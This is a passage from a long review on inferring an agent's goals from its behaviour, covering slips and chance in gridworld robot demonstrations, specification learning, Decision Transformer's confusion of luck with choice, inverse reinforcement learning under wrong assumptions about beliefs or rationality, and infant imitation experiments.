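The scores also show why an observer can't judge each rule separately. "Don't recharge while wet" scores −10 on its own, but adding it to "recharge" raises that task's score from 5 to 15. An agent that only had to avoid recharging while wet could stay away from the charger, so the rule explains a trip to the drying tile only if the agent also wants to charge. "Avoid lava" has the worst score, probably because an agent with no other aim would have stayed far from the lava instead of heading for the chargers.

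The failed demonstration in this test ran out of time, so it doesn't show whether the method can handle an agent that falls into a hazard. To test that, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used the single path from the start of their paper, in which the wind stops an agent from reaching yellow. They allowed 15 steps, set the slip probability to 1/32, and assumed that the agent would succeed 90% of the time. Under the causal model, the relative likelihood of "reach yellow and avoid red" was more than three times that of either half alone or of no task.

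The non-causal model ranked the true task, avoiding lava and recharging, last. Its relative log likelihoods were −2.83 for avoiding lava, −3.16 for recharging and −3.17 for both, so all three tasks were rated less likely than random movement. The order follows from the formula for failed paths. With p fixed at 0.9, the ratio (1 − p)/(1 − q) is smallest when q is smallest, so any failure most reduces the likelihood of the task that is hardest to do by chance.

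A three-to-one ratio is modest evidence, and someone who thought lava-seeking robots were common could reasonably remain unconvinced. The ratio also depends on one path and a success rate that the experimenters chose. But both models used the same path and the same assumptions, so their results differ because of how they account for chance.

### Making the calculation manageable

Working backwards from the end means considering every possible future. With four actions and two possible responses to each, ten steps produce 8¹⁰, or about a billion, paths, and the number grows exponentially with the number of steps.

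Most of these futures are redundant. Once the robot has touched lava, it has failed whatever it does next, so a program can replace everything that follows with a single result. Two histories that leave the robot on the same tile, equally wet and with the same time remaining, have identical futures, so the program needs to store those futures only once. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia do this with binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing yes-or-no functions that engineers had long used to check circuits. They turn each action into a few yes-or-no decisions and each chance event into a few coin flips, so that a slip with probability 1/32 becomes five coins all landing heads.

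The soft maximum of four equal values is greater than any one of them by ln 4, so the program adds ln 4 each time it skips a choice that makes no difference. The diagram then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In the six-demonstration test, the diagram for the true task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

### A slip that reveals a hidden rule

Eight candidate rules are easy to compare one by one, but there are infinitely many possible rules. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the demonstrations to decide which rules to try.

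In one example, a robot tries to move left, but the wind pushes it down into water. It then detours to a brown drying tile before continuing. The observer already knows that the robot should reach yellow and avoid red, but that doesn't explain the detour, since there was a shorter way from the water to a charger. The detour makes sense if the shorter way would have broken a rule, such as "dry off before recharging".

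The slip helps identify the robot's task only because it put the robot somewhere it would not have chosen to go, where its next move would depend on its task. If the robot had always stayed dry, its behavior would never have shown the drying rule.

The program, known as DISS, turns this reasoning into a loop:

1. Propose a small automaton, a simple machine that reads the colours a robot visits and accepts or rejects the sequence. It must agree with all the labels collected so far, of which there are none at the start.
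2. Use the causal model to predict how an agent with that task would act, and find where the demonstrations are surprising.
3. Pick a path that the agent could have taken from there but didn't, and reverse its label. In the example, the short way from the water to the charger changes from a success to a failure.
4. Add this imagined example to the collection and start again, returning now and then to one of the best tasks found so far.

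Labels can also change in the other direction. If an agent takes a risky step along a ledge, the program may infer that some path after a slip would still have counted as a success, which makes the step look less reckless.

The program searches for the task with the lowest total of description length and surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations. Suppose that a robot without the drying rule would make the detour one time in 50, while a robot with the rule would make it nine times in ten. Adding the rule reduces the surprise from 3.9 to 0.1, so the rule is worth adding if it lengthens the description by less than 3.8. The same trade-off makes the program less likely to add a rule for every odd step.

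Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests in which a gust replaced one move in 32. In the first, the program was given the rules about recharging and avoiding lava, and only the unfinished path with the detour. Within five rounds, it found a probable task that included the drying rule. In the second, it was given no information about the task except two complete paths, one of which went straight to a charger. It again learned the drying rule, and also that touching lava meant permanent failure, though neither path touched lava. In both tests, it found better tasks in fewer rounds than a program that tried automata in order of size, or a version of DISS that chose at random where to depart from the demonstrations.

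The automata it found differed from the true one mainly in what they accepted after the robot had reached a charger, where the demonstrations provided little evidence. No search method can overcome this lack of evidence. For example, nobody can learn that red is forbidden by watching a robot on a grid with no red tiles.

### Adding words

A person teaching a robot can also describe the task, though people often leave things out. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) combined DISS with a language model that reads a written description. When they asked a language model to write out the automaton, its structure seemed random. They had more success with short questions, such as whether visiting red and then blue would be acceptable, which the model could answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

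The "unsure" option was important because it let the program leave a question open and settle it from the demonstrations. Without it, the model would often write in its reasoning that the answer was unknown, then give a definite one anyway, which added rules to the automaton that nobody had stated.

The tests used the same drying task, two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a weak model by today's standards. Many runs found the task exactly when the program queried the language model, but without queries the program failed to match the true task's score in the rounds allowed. Even when the description contained every rule, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds of learning from the demonstrations. It might need fewer with a better language model, but if the description omits the drying rule, the robot's detour is the only evidence of that rule.

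*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses a different source of error, which is mistakes in the records themselves, such as those caused by a failed sensor. The method starts from records that someone has marked as good or bad, and allows for up to a certain number of errors in each. It looks for a short rule that fits at least one version of each record within that limit. Under such errors, it recovered rules closer to the true ones than earlier methods did.

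Allowing for errors in the record helps if a camera falsely reports that a robot touched red. It doesn't help interpret a real slip, because the record of a slip is correct and the program has no model of the wind. If the program allowed for one error, it would disregard the touch whether a gust blew the robot onto red or the robot stepped there on purpose.

Most of these methods also need someone to supply the terms used in the rules, such as "red" or "wet". *LATMOS* (2025) avoids this by learning an automaton directly from sequences of observations. Engineers who can state the task themselves can instead use a language model to translate ordinary sentences into formal rules. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that some translation methods guarantee that the result is correct.

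### When a program mistakes luck for choice

The mistake in the 2018 formula also occurs in Decision Transformer, a popular method from 2021 for training programs to act. It trains a sequence model on records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the situation and the total score that followed. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high score, and the model does what agents with high scores did in that situation. This works only if those agents' actions caused their scores.

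Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how it fails with a gambling game in which a player chooses among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second is a bet that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The third is a bet that never pays exactly 1. The training records come from a player who chose each action a third of the time.

In two thirds of the records with a score of 1, the player took the sure payment, and in the other third the player won the bet. A program that copies these records will therefore bet a third of the time, for an average score of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data will not help, because the proportions correctly describe what winners did but don't measure how likely each choice is to win.

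The same thing happens with the robot's two routes. If robots choose between them at random, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, of those that reach the charger will have taken the riskier route. This is almost exactly the non-causal model's figure, which approaches that value as the weight on success increases. In effect, the model describes even an agent that puts great weight on success as a random one that happened to succeed.

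Paster and colleagues prove that, in general, a program that copies behaviour in this way can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that past agents achieved it gives no extra information about how the world responded to their actions. Winning the bet violates this condition, because the bet always paid for those who won. The standard tests for these programs had hidden the problem because they were mostly simulated running and Atari games, where chance plays little part.

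Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups. One network assigns the groups while another tries to predict the world's next response, and the training penalises any grouping that helps the prediction. The groups can then reflect how the agents behaved, but not how lucky they were. ESPER replaces each record's score with the average for its group, so a winning bet counts as −2.5 along with all the losing ones. Paster and colleagues compared it with Decision Transformer and with CQL, which estimates how good each action is on average. On this scale, 1 is the best average score any policy could achieve:

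| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Copying successful runs isn't always harmful. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if success is yes-or-no and the copying is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one. The gambling game is consistent with this result. If success means scoring exactly 1, the original player succeeds half the time and the copier five times in six. The copier's average score is still poor because this definition of success ignores the size of the losses. Russo warns that counting every score above some threshold as a success can speed up learning but carries the same risk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*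 (2026) explains that asking for a high score favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

Even with the right definition of success, copying successful attempts can improve performance very little. In Russo's example, a player chooses equally often between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Copying the winning rounds raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the possible gain. The outcomes depended almost entirely on luck, so the player's choices in winning rounds were nearly the same as in losing rounds.

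Repeating the process can help, because each time someone collects new records from the copier and trains another on the successes, the odds of choosing the robot's riskier route are multiplied by 0.5/0.9. After ten rounds of exact copying, a robot that began by taking the riskier route half the time would take it less than 0.3% of the time. A learner with only one set of records has to use the failures too, since they are the only evidence of how often the same choice turns out badly.

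## When the observer is wrong about the agent's beliefs, skill or rationality

To infer an agent's goal from its choices, the observer needs to know what the agent believed about the world and how well it plans. An agent that is misinformed or plans badly may choose to enter a hazard it would rather avoid. An observer who assumes the agent is competent and well informed will then conclude that it wanted the hazard.

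### Four reasons for one choice

Suppose the air is still, the robot starts in the bottom left corner of the grid, and someone has moved the charger to the bottom right corner, with the three red tiles in between. The direct route takes four moves and the way round, through the middle row, takes six. The robot picks right and moves onto the first red tile. At least four kinds of robot would do this:

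- one that wants to be on lava;
- one that wants to charge and avoid lava, but makes a mistake and takes the red tiles for painted floor;
- one that wants to charge and avoid lava, but has its controls mixed up and expects "right" to move it up, onto the safe route;
- one that knows about the lava and its controls, but plans badly, always picking the move that brings it closest to the charger without checking what is in the way.

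If each of these robots picks right 97% of the time from this corner, the move leaves the odds between them unchanged, however often the observer sees it. Other observations can separate the four:

| Robot | Once it is on red | After someone explains what red means | When lava lies off its route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants lava | Stays there | Picks right again | Makes a detour to reach it |
| Thinks red is paint | Carries on to the charger | Goes round | Ignores it |
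| Has its controls mixed up | Tries to get off | Picks right again | Sets off in the wrong direction |
| Plans badly | Carries on to the charger | Picks right again | Ignores it |

No single column separates all four. Repeating an action despite its drawbacks is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems. If entering red drains the battery, a robot that keeps doing it may want lava very much, or it may plan so badly that it never takes the drain into account.

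### Inferring how the agent thinks the world works

The robot with mixed-up controls looks clumsy to anyone who judges it by what its controls really do. Judged by what it thinks they do, its choices are excellent. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a method for inferring goals:

1. Watch the agent at tasks whose goals the observer already knows.
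2. Search for the dynamics under which its choices would have been close to the best available. These are the dynamics the agent seems to believe in.
3. Use the believed dynamics instead of the real ones to infer its goal in a new task.

The second step uses the maximum causal entropy calculation, but computes each action's value from the probabilities the agent believes instead of the real ones. Ordinary methods of learning dynamics would not work because they use the actual outcomes of actions, and the observer needs to know which outcomes the agent expected.

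One known task is not enough to work out what the agent believes its controls do. If the robot only ever heads for one charger, a belief that every control leads straight to that charger would explain any choice it makes. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They also try restricting the inferred beliefs to results that some available action could really produce.

The first tests used simulated users. One group moved around a seven-by-seven grid, where each of the 49 tiles was the target of a different task, with the labels on their four controls scrambled. The program could work out what these users thought each control did, and it was more accurate when it saw more tasks and when the scrambling was the same across the grid. Another simulated user steered a moving object with arrow keys, believing that the keys set its speed directly. The keys actually controlled its acceleration,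 so the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The program correctly inferred that this user assumed the object had no inertia.

In a further test on the grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover the goals of users with scrambled controls, but it succeeded when given the dynamics those users believed in. A method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from known goals.

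Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and their choices would have suited a slower version of the game, according to the program. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help. The helper worked out where the player expected a key press to take the spacecraft and fired whichever thruster would really take it there. With help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often.

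The players also rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. Agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, an increase that could have been due to chance. The players seem to have noticed the difference between what they pressed and what they were trying to do.

The study is weaker evidence that the program correctly inferred what the players believed. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player thinks about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The method would treat such players the same as players with false beliefs, though explaining the physics would help only those with false beliefs.

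The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs stay the same while the observer is learning them, which is false if a robot has just found out what "right" does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's errors generally made a similar assumption, that their policy was fixed.

### Temptation and inattention

Bad planning can follow a pattern too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied agents that may have false beliefs and may also give too much weight to nearby rewards. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. So the agent plans to wait for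 the $110, then abandons that plan when the $100 becomes available.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. A simple wish for doughnuts does not explain her path, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Her path makes sense if she preferred the cafe from a distance and the doughnuts up close. Beth has the same tastes but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. Her detour is therefore evidence that doughnuts attract her. Similarly, a robot might keep well away from lava because it does not trust itself nearby.

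The program of Evans and colleagues calculates how probable each of many possible agents is given the path, where the agents differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It often finds several good explanations. For example, if Beth's detour also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone that way for noodles, not knowing the shop was closed.

People reason in a similar way. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had been to the cafe before, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people who knew nothing about the agent wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

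Another 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people agreed, with a margin of error of seven points. A program that didn't model impatience would have concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues judged their program by whether it agreed with people, and they say the field needs other standards.

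An agent may also know about a hazard but fail to think about it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tended to ignore ice. The ice itself carried no penalty, but a car on it slid to one side 40% of the time and could then hit something.

An observer who does not know about the inattention might think that such a driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 runs. They gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about the future. The best fit was poor. The real driver used two patches of ice about equally, but the fitted driver mostly used the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

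So behaviour can sometimes count against a false explanation even without a special experiment, but some biases are harder to detect. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the program recovered tendencies to ignore ice or traffic cones well, but it was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers attended to parked cars almost regardless of their bias. The program also had access to the drivers' true rewards throughout, whereas an observer trying to find out whether a robot wants lava doesn't know the robot's rewards.

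### Planner and reward

These methods succeed partly because they consider only a few ways of planning badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without any such limit. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward function into choices, including all its skill, ignorance and bias. The first part of their argument is short:

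1. Watching an agent can reveal, at most, its complete policy.
2. The policy is the result of a planner working on a reward function.
3. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that policy from that reward function.
4. So even complete knowledge of the policy does not favour one reward function over another, unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

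The third premise is easy to prove, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Suppose a robot heads for the nearest red tile wherever it starts. All these descriptions fit:

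| Reward function | Planner | The robot, so described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on red, 0 elsewhere | Picks the action with the highest expected reward | A rational lava-seeker |
| −1 on red, 0 elsewhere | Picks the action with the lowest expected reward | A perfectly anti-rational lava-avoider |
| 0 everywhere | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the rewards | A robot with no preferences |
| 1 for whatever move it makes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | A robot that likes everything it does |

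The first two robots both pick down in column 2 of the middle row when there is a gust on one move in ten and only the next step counts. Picking down leads to red for certain, and picking right leads there one time in ten. These actions are worth 1 and 0.1 to the lava-seeker, which picks the higher value, and −1 and −0.1 to the lava-avoider, which picks the lower. The robots make the same choice on every tile, in any wind and over any number of steps, because reversing the sign of every reward and then picking the lowest total gives the same action as picking the highest total with the original rewards.

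The tests that separated the earlier four robots cannot separate these two. The anti-rational avoider stays on lava, makes detours to reach it and accepts a penalty to go back, because those are the worst things it can do by its own standards. Simplicity does not separate the two robots either, since their descriptions differ by little more than a couple of minus signs.

The descriptions in the last two rows are a problem because they are so short. A program that describes a planner and a reward function becomes a description of the policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy, and the pairs in the last two rows need hardly any description beyond that of the policy.

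An accurate account of a person would probably need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number can influence what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann base this claim on what psychologists know about human bias, but they present it as a conjecture. It may not hold for a simple robot, since "rational lava-seeker" is also a short description, though the problem of the mirror image remains even then.

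The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true description of a person is a single character, which would make it the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little space. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but choosing one built around the right answer would mean assuming what the observer is trying to find out.

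### What the observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that people's goals are unknowable. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions they did not get from behaviour alone. An observer can make these assumptions explicit.

If the observer assumes only that the robot does better at its goal than it would by moving at random, that rules out an anti-rational robot that wants to avoid lava and a robot with no preferences. The robot could still be one that likes everything it does, so the observer needs a further assumption, such as that goals concern where the robot ends up. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which describes a system that teaches robots by demonstration, makes the stronger assumption that the demonstrator plans sensibly within limits and may be imperfect both in choosing steps and in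 carrying them out.

Another approach is to calibrate on tasks whose goals are known, as Reddy and colleagues did. If someone tells the robot to reach a green tile and it goes straight there, the observer has grounds for thinking that its planner works. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also uses known goals, but doesn't model the planner. It trains a program on many examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that the program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The program could learn that a certain kind of fumbling usually means someone is trying to pick up a cup, without any theory of why people fumble.

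Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this gives the best answer the behaviour allows. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the program inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations made possible, even when they were very poor. But the people or robots it later observes must behave like those in the training data. A program trained on robots with working controls could still misread one whose controls are mixed up. Calibration also relies on knowing the goals in the training tasks, which can itself require an assumption about the person, such as that someone who volunteers to play Lunar Lander presumably wants to land.

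The observer can also look for evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to check whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, or from Bob's manner and calls when it is low.

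This works only if the parts of the program mean what they appear to mean. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and nothing in a human brain has a label. With a human Alice, it would be easier to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but drawing a conclusion from that assumes she will use the information sensibly. People also use other clues, such as one another's faces. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model agent's behaviour with its internal beliefs as well as with the facts. An observer needs this comparison to tell a robot that wants lava from one that thinks red is paint.

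### How much harm a small error does

An observer's assumptions about how an agent plans will never be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in them leads to a small error about the goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this on grids with lava. An agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal worth more, but 30% of its moves went in a direction it had not chosen. Agents that underestimated this risk headed for the goal even when the waypoint was close and easy to reach. An observer who assumed these agents knew the odds would overestimate how much they valued the goal.

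In these tests, a small error in the model of the agent caused only a small error in the inferred value of the goal. Hong and colleagues found the same in data from ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander. They also proved that the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, if both the true behaviour and the model satisfy a smoothness condition. Roughly, the condition is that if raising an option's value has made some other action less likely, raising its value further must not make that action likely again.

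Without this condition, even a tiny error about how the agent behaves can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues could construct such a case for any set of demonstrations in which actions vary continuously. They altered the agent's behaviour at exactly the demonstrated actions, which they think is unlikely to happen by chance.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that they compare reward functions by the distance between their values. Two reward functions can have nearly equal values and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale on which 0 means that two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 means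 that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the dynamics the agent is using, or about how much the agent discounts the future, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

For example, suppose the observer believes that gusts replace 10% of moves, but the robot knows the true figure is 11%. Skalse and Abate allow a reward to depend on a move and its result together, so a reward function could add 900 points whenever the robot picks right and a gust blows it onto red, and subtract 100 whenever it picks right and moves right. In a 10% wind these adjustments average 90 − 90 = 0, so the observer's model predicts the same behaviour with or without them, and they could be part of the inferred reward. In the true wind they average 99 − 89 = 10, which is as much as the charger was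 worth in the earlier example. Multiplying both adjustments by 100 would make picking right worth 1,000 in the true wind.

This reward function is implausible, and Skalse and Abate's result concerns the worst case, in which a single strange reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. The trick fails if rewards depend only on the tile, because the 900 points would also count when the robot picked down. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but the observer must then be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

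Watching the robot in different winds also helps. In a 20% wind, the two strange rewards would average 180 − 80 = 100, so they would change its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments if the observer has seen the agent in environments whose dynamics differ enough. The observer still needs to know those dynamics.

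Other errors do less damage. If the observer is wrong about the rationality parameter, the inferred rewards are too large or too small but still rank policies correctly, because a robot that is half as reliable but has rewards twice as large makes the same choices. Skalse and Abate report this, and so does *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as long as the method allows rewards of the necessary size. The latter also proves that an expert's slight mistake about the objective causes only a limited error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar bound for a learner that must model beliefs about hidden parts of a situation. With suitable settings, the resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in those beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter.

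The rationality parameter does matter when there are few demonstrations. In the grid tests of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it. An observer who expects near-perfect choices will read too much into one clumsy move. The parameter can also vary between choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it for choices that probably reflect a bias, so that they count for less. That paper applies the idea to people comparing the outputs of AI models, but an observer could also give less weight to a robot's moves in situations where the robot is known to misjudge its controls.

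No setting of this one parameter can represent every kind of bad planning. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent that moves on a grid and looks only a few steps ahead. It goes to a reward at the bottom because it cannot see a much better one at the top. An observer who assumes the agent makes random errors will infer that the two rewards are about equally good. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

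An observer who cannot tell which explanation is right can still make some predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new circumstances, given uncertainty about how it models the world. If nothing changes, all four robots that picked right in the bottom corner will probably do so again, so the observer can predict another entry without knowing the reason for the first.

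## How people and other animals tell accident from intent

Experiments suggest that children who can't yet say much already have some of the shared assumptions people use to judge what someone meant to do.

If an adult opens a box on purpose and a child then opens it too, the child may be copying the adult's goal or only the outcome. Psychologists therefore study failures and accidents, where the two differ.

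### "There!" and "Woops!"

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, used an adult's voice as the cue to intent. Twenty infants watched an adult handle objects in ways that produced interesting results. She said "There!" with some actions, as if she had meant them, and "Woops!" with others, as if they were accidents. When the infants had a turn, they copied almost twice as many "There!" actions as "Woops!" actions.

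The infants may have understood that the adult didn't mean to do the "Woops!" actions, or they may have learned a simpler rule, that anything followed by "Woops!" is not worth doing. An infant with that rule would copy the deliberate actions without any concept of intention.

Parents tend to put this understanding a little later. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents whether their child understood other people's mistakes, such as dropping a plate by accident (a slip, in this report's terms). From the answers, they estimated that half of children understand such mistakes by 18 to 19 months and three quarters by 22 to 23 months. They also estimated that half are aware of their own mistakes by 12 to 13 months. Parents may give later ages for understanding others' mistakes because they want more evidence than a difference in what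 a child copies.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, removed the vocal cue. With each of five objects, an adult tried and failed three times to do something, without commenting or looking disappointed. For example, he tried to hang a loop on a prong but dropped it too far to the left, then too far to the right, then too low. He also tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but his hand slipped off the end. The 18-month-olds who watched never saw any of the objects used successfully.

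Children who had seen the adult try and fail completed an average of 4.0 of the five acts, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the adult succeed, 1.0 for those who had seen the adult only handle the objects in other ways, and 1.2 for those who had seen no demonstration. Each group had ten children. Those who had seen the adult handle the objects in other ways often copied these arbitrary movements, so children of this age do copy what adults do. After a failed attempt, however, they usually did what the adult had been trying to do.

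Meltzoff then tested whether the movements alone would suggest the goal. Thirty children watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and another 30 watched a mechanical device with pincers make similar movements and slip off in the same way. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children who saw the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the device. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret people's movements, but not those of objects, in terms of goals.

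Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, proposed that the objects might have given the answer away. An adult who misses the prong still brings the loop close to it, which may be enough to suggest hanging it there. To test this, they showed some infants each object before and after the act, with a screen hiding the act itself. For others, an adult held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, then put them back. (The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult just held it still.) These are the percentages of possible acts that the infants completed:

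| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Before and after, with the act hidden | | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | | | 48% |
| Other handling of the objects | 20% | 25% | |

Infants who saw the parts held close together, with nobody attempting anything, did as well as those who saw failed attempts. Huang and colleagues also recorded what each infant did first. The 19-month-olds began with the target act 60% of the time after seeing it completed, but only 32% of the time after seeing failed attempts. The lower rate would be odd if they already knew what the adult wanted.

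These groups also had only ten infants each, so the lack of a significant difference between them is weak evidence that they were equal. An explanation based on the objects does not easily account for the results with Meltzoff's machine, which moved the dumbbell much as the person did. But Meltzoff used the machine with only one object, and it may have discouraged the children for some other reason.

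Later work makes it less likely that infants simply divide the world into people and things. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers* (2024) reports that infants from 6.5 months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot. A face isn't necessary either. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) describes an experiment in which 6.5-month-olds watched a featureless block go round an obstacle. The infants later looked longer when the block made a needless detour, as if they had expected it to be efficient, but only if it had earlier used two equally good routes rather than always the same one. Reaching the same place in different ways seems to have made the block look like an agent.

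### The lamp and the blanket

An observer may know what someone wanted but not whether they also meant to do it in a particular way. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király had an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. For some infants, she had a blanket loosely round her shoulders and her hands free. For others, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed with both hands. Infants copied the head touch much more often when the adult's hands had been free.

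Gergely and colleagues thought that the infants had considered what else the adult could have done. If her hands were free and she still used her head, she probably had a reason, so the head touch might matter. If she was holding the blanket, she used her head because she had to, and an infant with free hands didn't need to do the same. This reasoning resembles the argument that a robot's only possible move is not evidence of its goal.

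Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, had a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped tightly in a blanket is a strange sight, and infants who are looking at the blanket may take in less of what she does with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more:

| Condition | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
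| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands holding the blanket, which the infant had time to get used to | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

In the third condition, the adult wrapped herself up before a five-minute play session, during which she kicked a ball to the infant instead of throwing it. The infants had even more chance to notice that she couldn't use her hands, so on Gergely's account they should have ignored the head touch. Most copied it, as the distraction account predicts.

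The smiley faces provided less support, because they should have distracted the infants and reduced copying, but the 53% rate did not differ significantly from the rate in either original condition. Beisert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings rule out the rational explanation. That conclusion seems too strong for groups of this size. A defender of Gergely could also reply that someone who keeps her hands under a blanket through five minutes of play looks as if she is choosing not to use them.

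A third explanation, from Paulus and colleagues, is that infants copy the head touch when the adult's posture matches the posture they would need to do it themselves. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves as they lean forward, and in the original study the adult did so only when her hands were free. This explanation does not account for why infants copied the adult in the blanket once they were used to the blanket.

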